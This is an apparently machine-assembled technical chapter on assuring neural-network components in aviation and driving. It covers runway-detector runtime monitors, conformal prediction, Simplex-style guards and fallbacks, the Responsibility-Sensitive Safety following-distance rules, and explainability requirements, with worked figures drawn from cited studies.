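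The test clearly detected faulty predictions, and it does not need the correct answer for comparison. But it can detect only errors that distort the runway's shape. If the network found all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the corners would fit together perfectly and the test would not detect the error. The test also depends on the stated uncertainties, which were slightly too small even for ordinary images.

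### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* converts a network's past errors into a margin with a statistical guarantee. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies it to runway boxes from two standard detectors, with a level of risk that the user chooses. In a simple version, developers set aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training. For each image, they measure how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole runway. They sort these *n* margins from smallest to largest, choose an acceptable risk α, and take the margin in this position:

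k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 images and a risk of 1 per cent, k is 990. If the 990th margin is 6 pixels, the system enlarges every new box by 6 pixels. The guarantee is then:

chance that the enlarged box contains the runway ≥ 1 − α

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the 999 others, the margin it needs is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99 per cent chance of being among the 990 smallest. This holds however bad the network is, though a bad network will have a margin so large that the box is useless. A monitor can therefore reject a detection when the enlarged box is too big to determine the aircraft's position. This works best in versions of the method where the margin varies with the difficulty of the image.

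The guarantee requires the new image and the set-aside images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Images drawn independently and at random from the same conditions are exchangeable. The guarantee does not apply if the 999 set-aside images show clear weather and the new one shows haze, or if the 999 come from ten airports and the aircraft is landing at an eleventh that looks different.

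Even when the images are exchangeable, the guarantee covers only the average over all of them. A 99 per cent rate could combine near-perfect results close to the runway with much worse ones several kilometres away. Conformal prediction also has the same practical limit as testing, because it needs a large number of images to guarantee a small risk. Since k cannot exceed n, the smallest risk it can guarantee with 999 images is 1 in 1,000, and a risk of 1 in 10 million would take about 10 million images.

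### Counting what a monitor gains and costs

A monitor that rejected every image would let no error through, but it would also make the detector useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that make this trade-off visible. In their general form, the measures compare how safe a system is, and how much of its task it completes, with and without the monitor. Dario and colleagues use a simpler form in which the detector is either right or wrong about each image:

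| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Detector is right | Useful output | *Availability cost* |
| Detector is wrong | *Residual hazard* | *Safety gain* |

Each entry is a share of all images, so the four add up to 1. Safety gain and residual hazard together equal the detector's error rate, since the monitor either catches an error or misses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, uses the same measures for cars.

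### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on a small, fast object detector called YOLOv5-n. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used another five runways for validation. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, each showing one runway.

The detector found 78.1 per cent of the runways, and 86.9 per cent of the boxes it drew were correct. The paper counts 20.2 per cent of the images as wrong. This is slightly less than the 21.9 per cent implied by the missed runways alone, but the difference is too small to affect the comparisons below.

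The residual hazard and availability cost in this table come from Dario and colleagues, and the last three columns are calculated from their figures. The final column gives the residual hazard if the same number of images were rejected at random.

| Monitors in use | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Accepted images that are wrong | Residual hazard with random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
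| None | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% | 0.202 |
| Conditions | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.161 |
| Unfamiliarity | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% | 0.163 |
| Model | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% | 0.181 |
| Conditions and unfamiliarity | 0.127 | 0.275 | 65.1% | 19.5% | 0.132 |
| Conditions and model | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72.3% | 17.6% | 0.146 |
| Unfamiliarity and model | 0.131 | 0.202 | 72.7% | 18.0% | 0.147 |
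| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% | 0.120 |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues note that this reduction nearly equals the sum of the reductions from each monitor alone, so the monitors mostly catch different errors.

The calculated columns show a smaller benefit. The monitors accept 59.2 per cent of the images, and the detector is wrong about 17.7 per cent of those, compared with 20.2 per cent when there is no monitor. A pilot or autopilot would therefore have only slightly more reason to trust an accepted position. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced the residual hazard to 0.120, so only 0.015 of the reduction comes from choosing the right images to reject, and most of it comes from rejecting so many.

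The model monitor was by far the most selective. The detector was wrong on 38 per cent of the images that this monitor rejected, compared with 22 per cent for each of the other two monitors. Adding the unfamiliarity monitor to the other two raised the availability cost from 0.203 to 0.311 without making the detector any more reliable on the accepted images.

This comparison slightly understates the value of the conditions monitor, which rejects images outside the landing cone even when the detector is right, because the safety claim does not cover them. Some of the lost availability is unavoidable if the system is to stay inside the ODD. Among images inside the cone, the other two monitors reduced the share that the detector got wrong from 19.6 to 17.7 per cent. Dario and colleagues chose a simple method for detecting unfamiliar inputs to illustrate their classification, and better methods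 may exist.

The residual hazard also combines missing positions with plausible but wrong ones, even though the wrong ones are more dangerous. The detector's scores imply about 1,990 boxes for 2,212 images, so at least 220 images had no box, about half of the images the detector got wrong. Scoring the two kinds of error separately would show how many misleading positions the monitors let through.

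Even so, the figures are far from what a landing system needs. Together, the three monitors miss 52 in 100 of the detector's errors, while the earlier runway example assumed a monitor that misses 1 in 100. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with excessive brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. They left out the conditions monitor, which cannot detect such changes. The table shows some of the results, with the shares of rejected images again calculated from the paper's figures:

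| Images | Wrong with no monitor | Rejected by unfamiliarity monitor | Residual hazard | Rejected by model monitor | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19.1% | 0.161 | 10.6% | 0.162 |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 0.062 | 14.3% | 0.204 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 0.327 | 17.0% | 0.326 |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.000 | 15.3% | 0.280 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.000 | 13.2% | 0.769 |

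The unfamiliarity monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero in 6 of the 15 tests, but only by rejecting almost every image. That is the right response to heavy noise, but with light noise it meant discarding the 68 per cent of images that the detector still got right. With medium frosted blur, which apparently changed the four image properties much less, the monitor was no better than chance. The detector was wrong about 40.6 per cent of the images the monitor accepted, slightly more than the 38.6 per cent for all images.

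With heavy noise, the model monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the errors and rejected nearly half of the images that the detector got right. A likely reason is that the detector often drew no box, so the monitor had no internal values to check. Dario and colleagues offer another reason, that noise disturbs both the monitor and the network whose values it uses. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the model monitor on the rest.

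### Unfamiliarity and error

An unfamiliarity monitor is useful only if the network tends to be wrong about unfamiliar images and right about familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues tested how far this is true. They combined three sets of ordinary images with images of new kinds of object, altered images, and images with small changes designed to mislead the network. They knew which images they had added, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every added image and accepts every ordinary one.

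Even this perfect detector missed errors. The easiest case was when the added images showed new kinds of object, because the network could not classify any of them correctly. In at least half of those tests, the detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more when the added images were altered or attacked, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

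"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. In one example, Guérin and colleagues brightened images in steps, and a network's classification accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 per cent. The experimenter must choose the point at which the images become out-of-distribution. Checking whether the network classified a labelled image correctly requires no such choice, so Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. The choice of test matters because the monitor that is best at finding unfamiliar images is not always the best at finding errors.

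More recent work supports them. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find OOD inputs did worse at finding a model's failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that researchers still mostly evaluate the two tasks separately, although a system in use meets both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular methods make mistakes even at finding unfamiliar inputs, because a network can be uncertain about a familiar image, such as one of a distant runway, and its internal values for an unfamiliar image can look ordinary. They find that larger models and more data do not fix this.

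The best argument for unfamiliarity monitors is that the measured error rate, which is the evidence for premise 3, no longer applies once the camera produces images unlike those used to measure it. Rejecting such an image is reasonable even if the detector would have been right. Dario and colleagues make a similar argument from precaution and add that a high rejection rate under heavy corruption is acceptable because such corruption is rare.

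This defence works for heavy noise or a failing camera. It is weaker for ordinary flights, since the monitor rejected 19.1 per cent of the unaltered images. If it cut off 1 per cent at each end of its four distributions, it should have rejected at most about 8 per cent of images like those in training. The higher figure suggests that 22 runways were too few to show what ordinary runway images look like. More varied training images would widen the monitor's limits as well as improve the detector.

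### From single frames to a whole approach

A passenger's safety depends on the whole approach, which may produce 800 frames. The effect of single-frame error rates on an approach depends on how closely the results of different frames are related. If each frame were independent, the three monitors together would reject all ten frames in a given second only about once in 8,000 times. The system would nearly always have a recent position, and later software could discard isolated wrong ones. If instead every frame of an approach shared the same result, 41 per cent of approaches would have no accepted position, and another 10.5 per cent would have a wrong position throughout, without any warning. Real approaches fall somewhere between these two cases.

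A driving simulation by Guerin and colleagues shows how misleading frame-by-frame scores can be. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and the car braked if its detector found a person in a danger zone. The monitor stopped the car when an image had too little contrast or when a detected object appeared implausibly suddenly. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults and scored the monitor in two ways:

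| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Counting accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors and had few false alarms when evaluated by the first method. When evaluated by the second, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80 per cent, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A landing system that abandoned the approach at the first alarm would have the same problem. Even with one false alarm per 1,000 independent frames, it would abandon 55 per cent of good approaches.

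False alarms can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone making an emergency landing in a city. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured by the unsafe landing areas it rejected, but only 0.108 when measured by where the drone would actually have landed, because the monitor sometimes rejected a good area when no other was available. For the runway detector, the danger of a false alarm depends on how close the aircraft is to the ground and on which fallback takes over.

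### Rules about time

A monitor can avoid reacting to every bad frame by using rules about how long a problem lasts. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), from NASA, applies such rules to a network that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction, and an ordinary controller then steers.

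The team uses two tools, SYSAI and R2U2. Before deployment, SYSAI finds the conditions under which the system works. It runs the complete system in a flight simulator and builds a statistical model of which conditions lead to success. It then chooses each new test near the boundary the model predicts between safe and unsafe conditions. This saves a lot of time, since each simulated run takes about three minutes. R2U2 runs on the aircraft and checks rules once or ten times a second. Many of the limits it checks come from SYSAI's results.

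R2U2's rules use *temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with statements about time. One rule for the heading error *h* is:

(−10° ≤ h ≤ 10°) or not H[2 s](h < −10° or h > 10°)

H[2 s] means "throughout the last two seconds", so the rule raises an alarm only once a heading error of more than 10 degrees has lasted two seconds. Another rule can allow no more than three such errors in 20 seconds. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) adds rules against, among other things, outputs that freeze, jump about or make the aircraft weave from side to side, and against staying near the right-hand edge of the runway while still pointing right.

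SYSAI found weaknesses that an engineer might not have guessed. The developers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. It worked well around midday but failed in the afternoon, when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. He and Schumann therefore wrote a rule that permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., although their analysis showed performance dropping after 2 p.m. Time of day is also only a proxy for the shadow, which depends on the season and the direction of the runway too.

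A speck of dirt on the lens did no harm in most places, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the system fail. The monitor compares the position of the dirt with a map of these sensitive areas, so it can ignore harmless specks. A second network performed worse overall but coped better with dirt, so the system can switch to it when a speck is in a sensitive area. This combination addresses the main weakness of the runway monitors, because it bases rejections on conditions known to make this particular system fail. However, neither paper reports the residual hazard or the loss of availability, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

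In a shorter conference version, He and Schumann give a rule for switching between networks. The system may change to the second network only if that network has been inactive for 20 seconds, the time is past 11 a.m. and the image has been too blurred for 10 seconds. The delays keep the system from switching back and forth repeatedly. They are acceptable during taxiing because the monitor limits the aircraft to 5 metres per second, so it travels at most 10 metres in two seconds. On approach, an aircraft travels 140 metres in two seconds and 700 metres in ten.

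## Guards and fallback controllers that can overrule the component

Detecting an error prevents harm only if something acts on the alarm in time. Premise 4 therefore also requires a guard that can block or replace a dangerous action, and a *fallback*, which is a simpler controller or procedure that takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have paired complex controllers with simple ones for decades. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, reports that Seto and colleagues proposed the name *Simplex architecture* in 1998 and that Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides the design into three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system. A high-assurance controller may perform less well, but engineers can show that it is safe. A decision module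 switches to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance controller's actions could become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

The standards organisation ASTM has adapted this design for aircraft, mainly drones, under the name *runtime assurance*. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through aviation's usual design checks, such as a neural network. Designers surround it with four parts that have gone through those checks. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values. A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both. One or more recovery functions can keep the aircraft safe, and a switch passes on the output that the monitor selects.

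The standard uses two limits. The aircraft must never cross the *predefined bounds*. The *trigger threshold* lies inside them, and crossing it makes the monitor select a recovery function. A drone that must stay below 120 metres might have its threshold at 110 metres. The gap must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch and recover. If the recovery function brings the drone back below 110 metres, the complex function may resume control. If the drone passes 120 metres, the runtime assurance system has failed.

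ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies:

coverage = (states that at least one recovery function can handle) ∩ (states in which at least one monitor can detect trouble)

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. If a drone's monitor works in any wind but its recovery function works only in winds up to 15 metres per second, stronger winds are outside the coverage. Designers must then add a recovery function for stronger winds or forbid flight in them.

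Adding a guard does not relax the safety requirement. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include members of the group that revised the standard, say the protective parts need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. For a level A system, the most demanding work moves from the network to the monitor, switch and fallback. This helps because engineers can specify and review those parts line by line. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such designs where complete verification is infeasible. It proposes testing to find failure modes and set thresholds, and verification to provide the safety limits.

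The standard's worked example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, where the unassured function is the human pilot. The pilot flies until impact is imminent. The system then takes control, steers the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot.

### While the fallback can still work

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from that state onward. The switch has to act while the system is still in a recoverable state. For example, if a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and is one metre from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

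Suppose a car at that speed needs half a second before its brakes work and then slows at 5 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 50 metres away. A guard that checks the distance every tenth of a second must brake at 52 metres, because the car covers two metres between checks.

Now suppose an obstacle is 45 metres away but the guard receives a distance of 60 metres. The guard's rule and arithmetic are correct, but it lets the car continue. If the reported distance stays 15 metres too long, the guard will brake only when the obstacle is 35 metres away, and the car will hit it at about 12 metres per second (44 km/h). A mathematical proof that the guard applies its rule correctly would not prevent this collision.

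An aircraft's state includes its position, speed and attitude, so its recoverable set is much harder to calculate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes *explicit* monitors, which use a safe set that engineers calculated in advance, from *implicit* monitors, which predict during operation what the fallback would do from the current state. A set calculated in advance needs little computing power during operation but is usually too restrictive. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two approaches by analysing several fallback controllers in advance and adjusting their safe sets to current conditions. In three runs, the method kept the vehicle's sideways deviation below one metre. A fallback took over three times in total, for at most 1.05 seconds.

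*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an implicit method for aircraft. The guard predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the fallback manoeuvre began now. The current state is recoverable if that path breaks no limit and ends in a smaller set of states where the fallback is known to remain safe. The guard then calculates a margin *h*, which is either the lowest safety margin along the path or the margin by which the path ends inside the smaller set, whichever is less.

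Instead of switching abruptly, the guard mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the guard starts to intervene. At the edge of the recoverable set, *h* is 0 and λ is 1, so the fallback has full control. When βh is 3, λ is 0.05 and the pilot has nearly full control.

### Fourteen tests on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested this guard in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base. An AI pilot can fly the aircraft, but in these tests the guard supervised a human. The limits included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a virtual fence and a range of 0.2 to 4 g. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. In several tests the pilot tried to break the limits.

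The guard completed all 14 test points, and the aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the fence. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because the guard's model oversimplified how the aircraft's controls responded. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed slightly. The guard also began to intervene fairly far from the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary.

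Fourteen successes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The case for the guard therefore depends mainly on its mathematical guarantee, which holds for a simplified model of the aircraft that ignores mass distribution, wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to help prevent this.

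### Guards that need no AI

The F-16's guard had numerical limits, and ordinary instruments measured how close the aircraft was to them, so the guard did not have to recognise anything. Bloomfield and Rushby give the similar example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a *geofence*, a defined block of airspace. Conventional navigation determines where the drone is, and conventional guidance can turn it back. The AI may fly the drone badly without taking it outside the fence. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center in which a breach of the fence ends the flight, so that the drone does not reach populated areas.

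*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls a region of safe operation a *viability domain*. A nuclear reactor's protection system can keep the reactor within such a domain using a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without a detailed picture of the core. Designers can sometimes make a simple guard possible by changing the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own track instead of on a road shared with pedestrians.

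A self-driving car on an ordinary street has no such boundary. Engineers can write and check the braking formula, which is part of what Bloomfield and Rushby call the *domain model*, the description of how things move. But the distance to a pedestrian is part of the *local model*, the description of what is around the car now, which usually comes from learned perception. The 15-metre error in the braking example was in the local model. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that if the monitor itself needs AI, assuring it may be at least as difficult as assuring the function it protects.

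Bloomfield and Rushby compare several designs. The table summarises their assessment:

| Protection around the AI | Source of the guard's information | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No |
| Conventional backup guard | Its own simple sensing | Yes, if the guard covers the hazards, though it may intervene crudely |
| Guard on planned actions | The AI's local model | No, because both use the same perception errors |
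| Guard on planned actions | A separate learned local model | No, though the diversity may help |
| Guard on planned actions | One local model built from diverse perception systems | Only weakly |
| Guard on planned actions, plus conventional backup | Learned local model for the guard, simple sensing for the backup | Yes, and the backup should have to act less often |

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

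Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the best-known set of rules for guarding planned actions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which they developed at the company Mobileye, turns common-sense duties of a driver into formulas. The rule for following distance that Koopman and colleagues examined is part of it. In full, the minimum distance is:

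d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − w² / (2 × B)

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *w* that of the car in front. The following car may accelerate at up to *a* during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than *B*. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8, the minimum distance is about 29 metres. If the gap falls below the minimum, the following car must brake until the gap is safe again. Other rules deal with sideways distance, right of way and places with limited visibility.

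*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following RSS do not collide in the direction of travel, and showed how to turn the verified model into Python code without losing the proof. This is strong evidence that the rule works, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of the rule's inputs. If perception measures the speed of the car in front as 20 metres per second when it is actually 15, the guard enforces a minimum distance of 29 metres instead of the 40 required. If perception misses that car, the guard has no distance to check.

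Bloomfield and Rushby criticise RSS and similar proposals because the guard uses the same local model as the system it is meant to protect. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, lists later work on a version that allows for uncertain perception. The rules also assume limits on other drivers' behaviour. If the car in front hits something and stops almost at once, the car behind may crash into it but would not be responsible under RSS.

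### Why two channels may not multiply safety

Designers can respond to shared perception errors by building two separate channels, each able to prevent the accident. If each fails on one demand in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the two failure rates in this way "simplistic" because some situations are hard for any system.

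Suppose that all failures occur in the hardest 1 per cent of cases, where each channel fails 1 per cent of the time. Each channel still fails once in 10,000 demands overall:

0.01 × 0.01 = 1/10,000

But even if the channels fail independently within the hard cases, the chance that both fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1/1,000,000

This is 100 times worse than the simple multiplication suggests. More generally, if both channels have the same chance θ of failing on a given case, the rate of joint failure is the average of θ², which equals:

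(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases. The simple multiplication leaves out this variance, so its result is correct for such channels only if every case is equally hard.

Channels with different weaknesses fail together less often. If no case is hard for both channels, the joint failure rate in this example falls to zero. In a landing system, haze can mislead two neural networks that use the same camera, even if their training images differ. Haze does not affect GPS, and radio interference can disrupt GPS without affecting the camera.

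Nobody can confirm a joint failure rate of one in 100 million by ordinary testing, because that would take 300 million demands without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but say that engineers have no good way to show how much more. They also doubt that any set of test cases would have included the San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim several yards.

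### A guard that may contain no faults

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby published a different argument in 2012. It does not require the two channels' failures to be independent. Let A be a complex channel and B a guard so simple that it may contain no faults at all. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it contains a fault. Assume, pessimistically, that a faulty B fails every time A does. Then:

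chance that both fail ≤ chance that A fails × chance that B contains a fault

If an AI component, A, fails once in 10,000 demands and engineers are 99 per cent confident that its guard, B, is free of faults, the probability that A fails on a demand and B contains a fault is one in a million. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B's faults, unlike its failures, do not depend on the situation. A difficult image that makes A fail does not change whether B's design contains a fault.

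The result averages over the engineers' uncertainty about whether B contains a fault, so an operator should not expect to see that failure rate. A's errors never get through if B is fault-free, but if B contains a fault, the system may fail as often as A, once in 10,000 demands, in every aircraft that carries it. Someone has to decide whether a 1 per cent chance of that is acceptable. The estimates for A and B must also not depend on the same mistake, such as a requirement that both teams misunderstood.

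The argument provides almost no support for a learned guard, which is nearly certain to contain a fault. It works best for guards like the geofence. It could also support the GPS and height check on the runway detector, provided that those instruments work. Even then, if the detector gives a sustained wrong position on one approach in 1,000 and the target is one in 10 million, engineers need 99.99 per cent confidence that the guard has no faults.

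### Simulated roads and small drones

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested guards that detect obstacles without machine learning. The guards' software groups the points measured by a laser scanner (LiDAR) into objects. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the software. This minimum height increases with distance. The guards do not determine what an obstacle is, but they can brake for one that the main system has missed.

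The researchers ran ten simulated drives for each design and made the learned driving system fail to detect a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unguarded car hit it every time, and the guarded cars never did. When the obstacle was in the next lane, even the unguarded car passed safely. A guard that braked without knowing where the lanes were let the car finish only 1 of 10 drives. A guard that also used the learned system's lane estimates let it finish 7 of 10, though each took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5.

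Using those estimates makes the guard depend on learned perception again. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, by which they mean that neither feeds into the other. But in their simulation the same network did both, using the same sensors, so one difficult scene could affect both. They acknowledge that if both fail, the new guard may offer less protection than the old one, and they exclude this case from the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered a pedestrian crossing the road, as in Tempe.

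Two studies of drones show larger differences in performance but weaker guarantees. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned flight controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts at one mission. With a guard, it succeeded in 19 or 20, depending on the test, so almost half of the attempts still failed. In a wider set of 180 missions, a rule that holds the drone back from obstacles was active for an average of 12.9 seconds per mission, so the guard was part of normal flying.

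*RAYA* (2026) describes flights by a small real drone in the wind from two fans. Each controller flew five times with altered aerodynamics and five times with a loss of motor power that the controllers' models did not include. Three comparison controllers never completed the mission of six figure-eights. In one flight, RAYA touched the floor, recovered and finished the course. However, RAYA uses a neural network to estimate which states are recoverable, so the safety argument for it faces the same problems as one for any other learned component.

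### When the guard should have done nothing

A needless intervention can be fatal. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after an automatic function called MCAS, responding to false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the crashes to a failure to address the hazard of a single faulty sensor. ASTM's input manager addresses this kind of problem by checking data for consistency before they reach the monitor, but this works only if there is something to compare them with.

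ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between controllers. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the main system may have to take the guard into account. A car might correctly plan to drive over an empty cardboard box, but its emergency system might then detect an unknown object and brake hard. An intermediate safety system could have changed lanes earlier to avoid the box.

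Nuclear power stations use layers of control. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system acts only when those are not enough. The limitation system reduces the number of disruptive shutdowns, so it is useful even if it is less thoroughly assured than the shutdown system. For cars, the simplest last layer is emergency braking, which leaves many hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

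### Nowhere safe to retreat to

An aircraft on approach cannot stop as a train usually can, so its fallback is a *go-around*, in which it stops descending and climbs away. On a three-degree path at 70 metres per second, the aircraft descends at about 3.7 metres per second. If it continues at that rate for two seconds while the system responds, then pulls up at 2 metres per second squared, it loses about 11 metres before it starts to climb. On these assumptions, it can recover with a go-around from any height above 11 metres, and the runway detector's ODD ends well above that, at 30 metres.

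The calculation assumes that the engines work and that the aircraft has enough fuel for another approach. Without enough fuel, going around may be more dangerous than continuing with a doubtful position. Repeated interventions can cause this shortage, since every go-around uses fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that guards usually check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. It proposes checking whether each command leaves enough of the remaining budget to complete the mission. An aircraft's guard could require a diversion to another airport while there is still enough fuel to get there.

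### Handing control to a person

ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a "catch-all" safety pilot, a common arrangement in test flights, who takes over whenever an experimental controller misbehaves. Such a pilot expects trouble, but a crew that has watched hundreds of successful automatic landings may need several seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and act.

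If the crew takes five seconds instead of two to begin the go-around, the aircraft needs about 22 metres of height. If they take eight, it needs about 33 metres, so an alarm just before the end of the detector's ODD comes too late. The ASTM standard requires a recovery function's output to be available when the monitor selects it, which is hard to show when the recovery function is a pilot who may be distracted. It is safer to make an automatic recovery function the first fallback and the pilot the second, as one of the standard's examples does for a learned autopilot.

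### Driving models with nothing to inspect

Some driving systems use a single *end-to-end* network to turn sensor data into steering and speed commands, with no separate local model that a guard could check. Some of these networks also output detected objects or lanes, but the driving commands may not depend on those outputs, so a network could correctly detect a pedestrian and still steer towards them.

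The lack of a separate planner also limits how a guard can respond. Bansal and colleagues wanted their guard to send the location of a missed obstacle back to the driving system so that the system could plan a new route. TransFuser++, the end-to-end network in their main simulation, could not accept this information, so the guard could only slow or stop the car. In another simulator, where the driving system could replan, the car completed 29 of 39 drives.

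A guard for an end-to-end network therefore needs its own perception, and the range of that perception limits the car's speed. In the braking example, if the guard can only guarantee detecting obstacles within 30 metres, the car must travel no faster than 15 metres per second (54 km/h), even if the network can detect obstacles farther away.

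## What explanations contribute to a safety argument

Premise 5 is that there is reason to expect the same performance on untested inputs. Test results alone give only limited support for it, because two runway detectors can score alike when only one depends on tyre marks. An *explanation* is a human-readable account of why a learned component produces its outputs, in one case or in general. An explanation that could show which detector depends on tyre marks would support premise 5 in a way that more images from the same airports could not.

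People also want explanations for other purposes, and an explanation that suits one reader can mislead another.

| Use | Reader | What the explanation must be true of |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong reasons during development | Engineers | Some real weakness, often enough to be worth following up |
| Supporting a claim about untested inputs | A regulator or independent assessor | The network's behaviour across the whole ODD |
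| Helping an operator decide in the moment | A pilot, nurse or doctor | The output the operator is about to act on |
| Reconstructing an accident | Investigators | What the installed version of the network did with the input it received |

Of these uses, development carries the least risk, because engineers can check an explanation by experiment, and a misleading one costs them only some time. An assessor who relies on an explanation to cover images that nobody has collected cannot check it this way.

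### EASA's two audiences

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a learned component produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Under its 2024 concept paper, developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and safety investigators need detail about the model's inner workings, while end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, need explanations suited to the operation. The aims EASA lists for end-user explanations include building trust, anticipating the system's behaviour and understanding its decisions. Building trust is a risky aim because an explanation that raises a crew's trust in a wrong position is worse than no explanation.

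For explanations aimed at developers and investigators, EASA requires applicants to list the readers, establish what each one needs and document the methods used. These needs include detecting remaining bias and helping to show that the system has no unintended behaviour. EASA distinguishes explanations of the whole model from explanations of a single output, and acknowledges that methods for both are still being researched.

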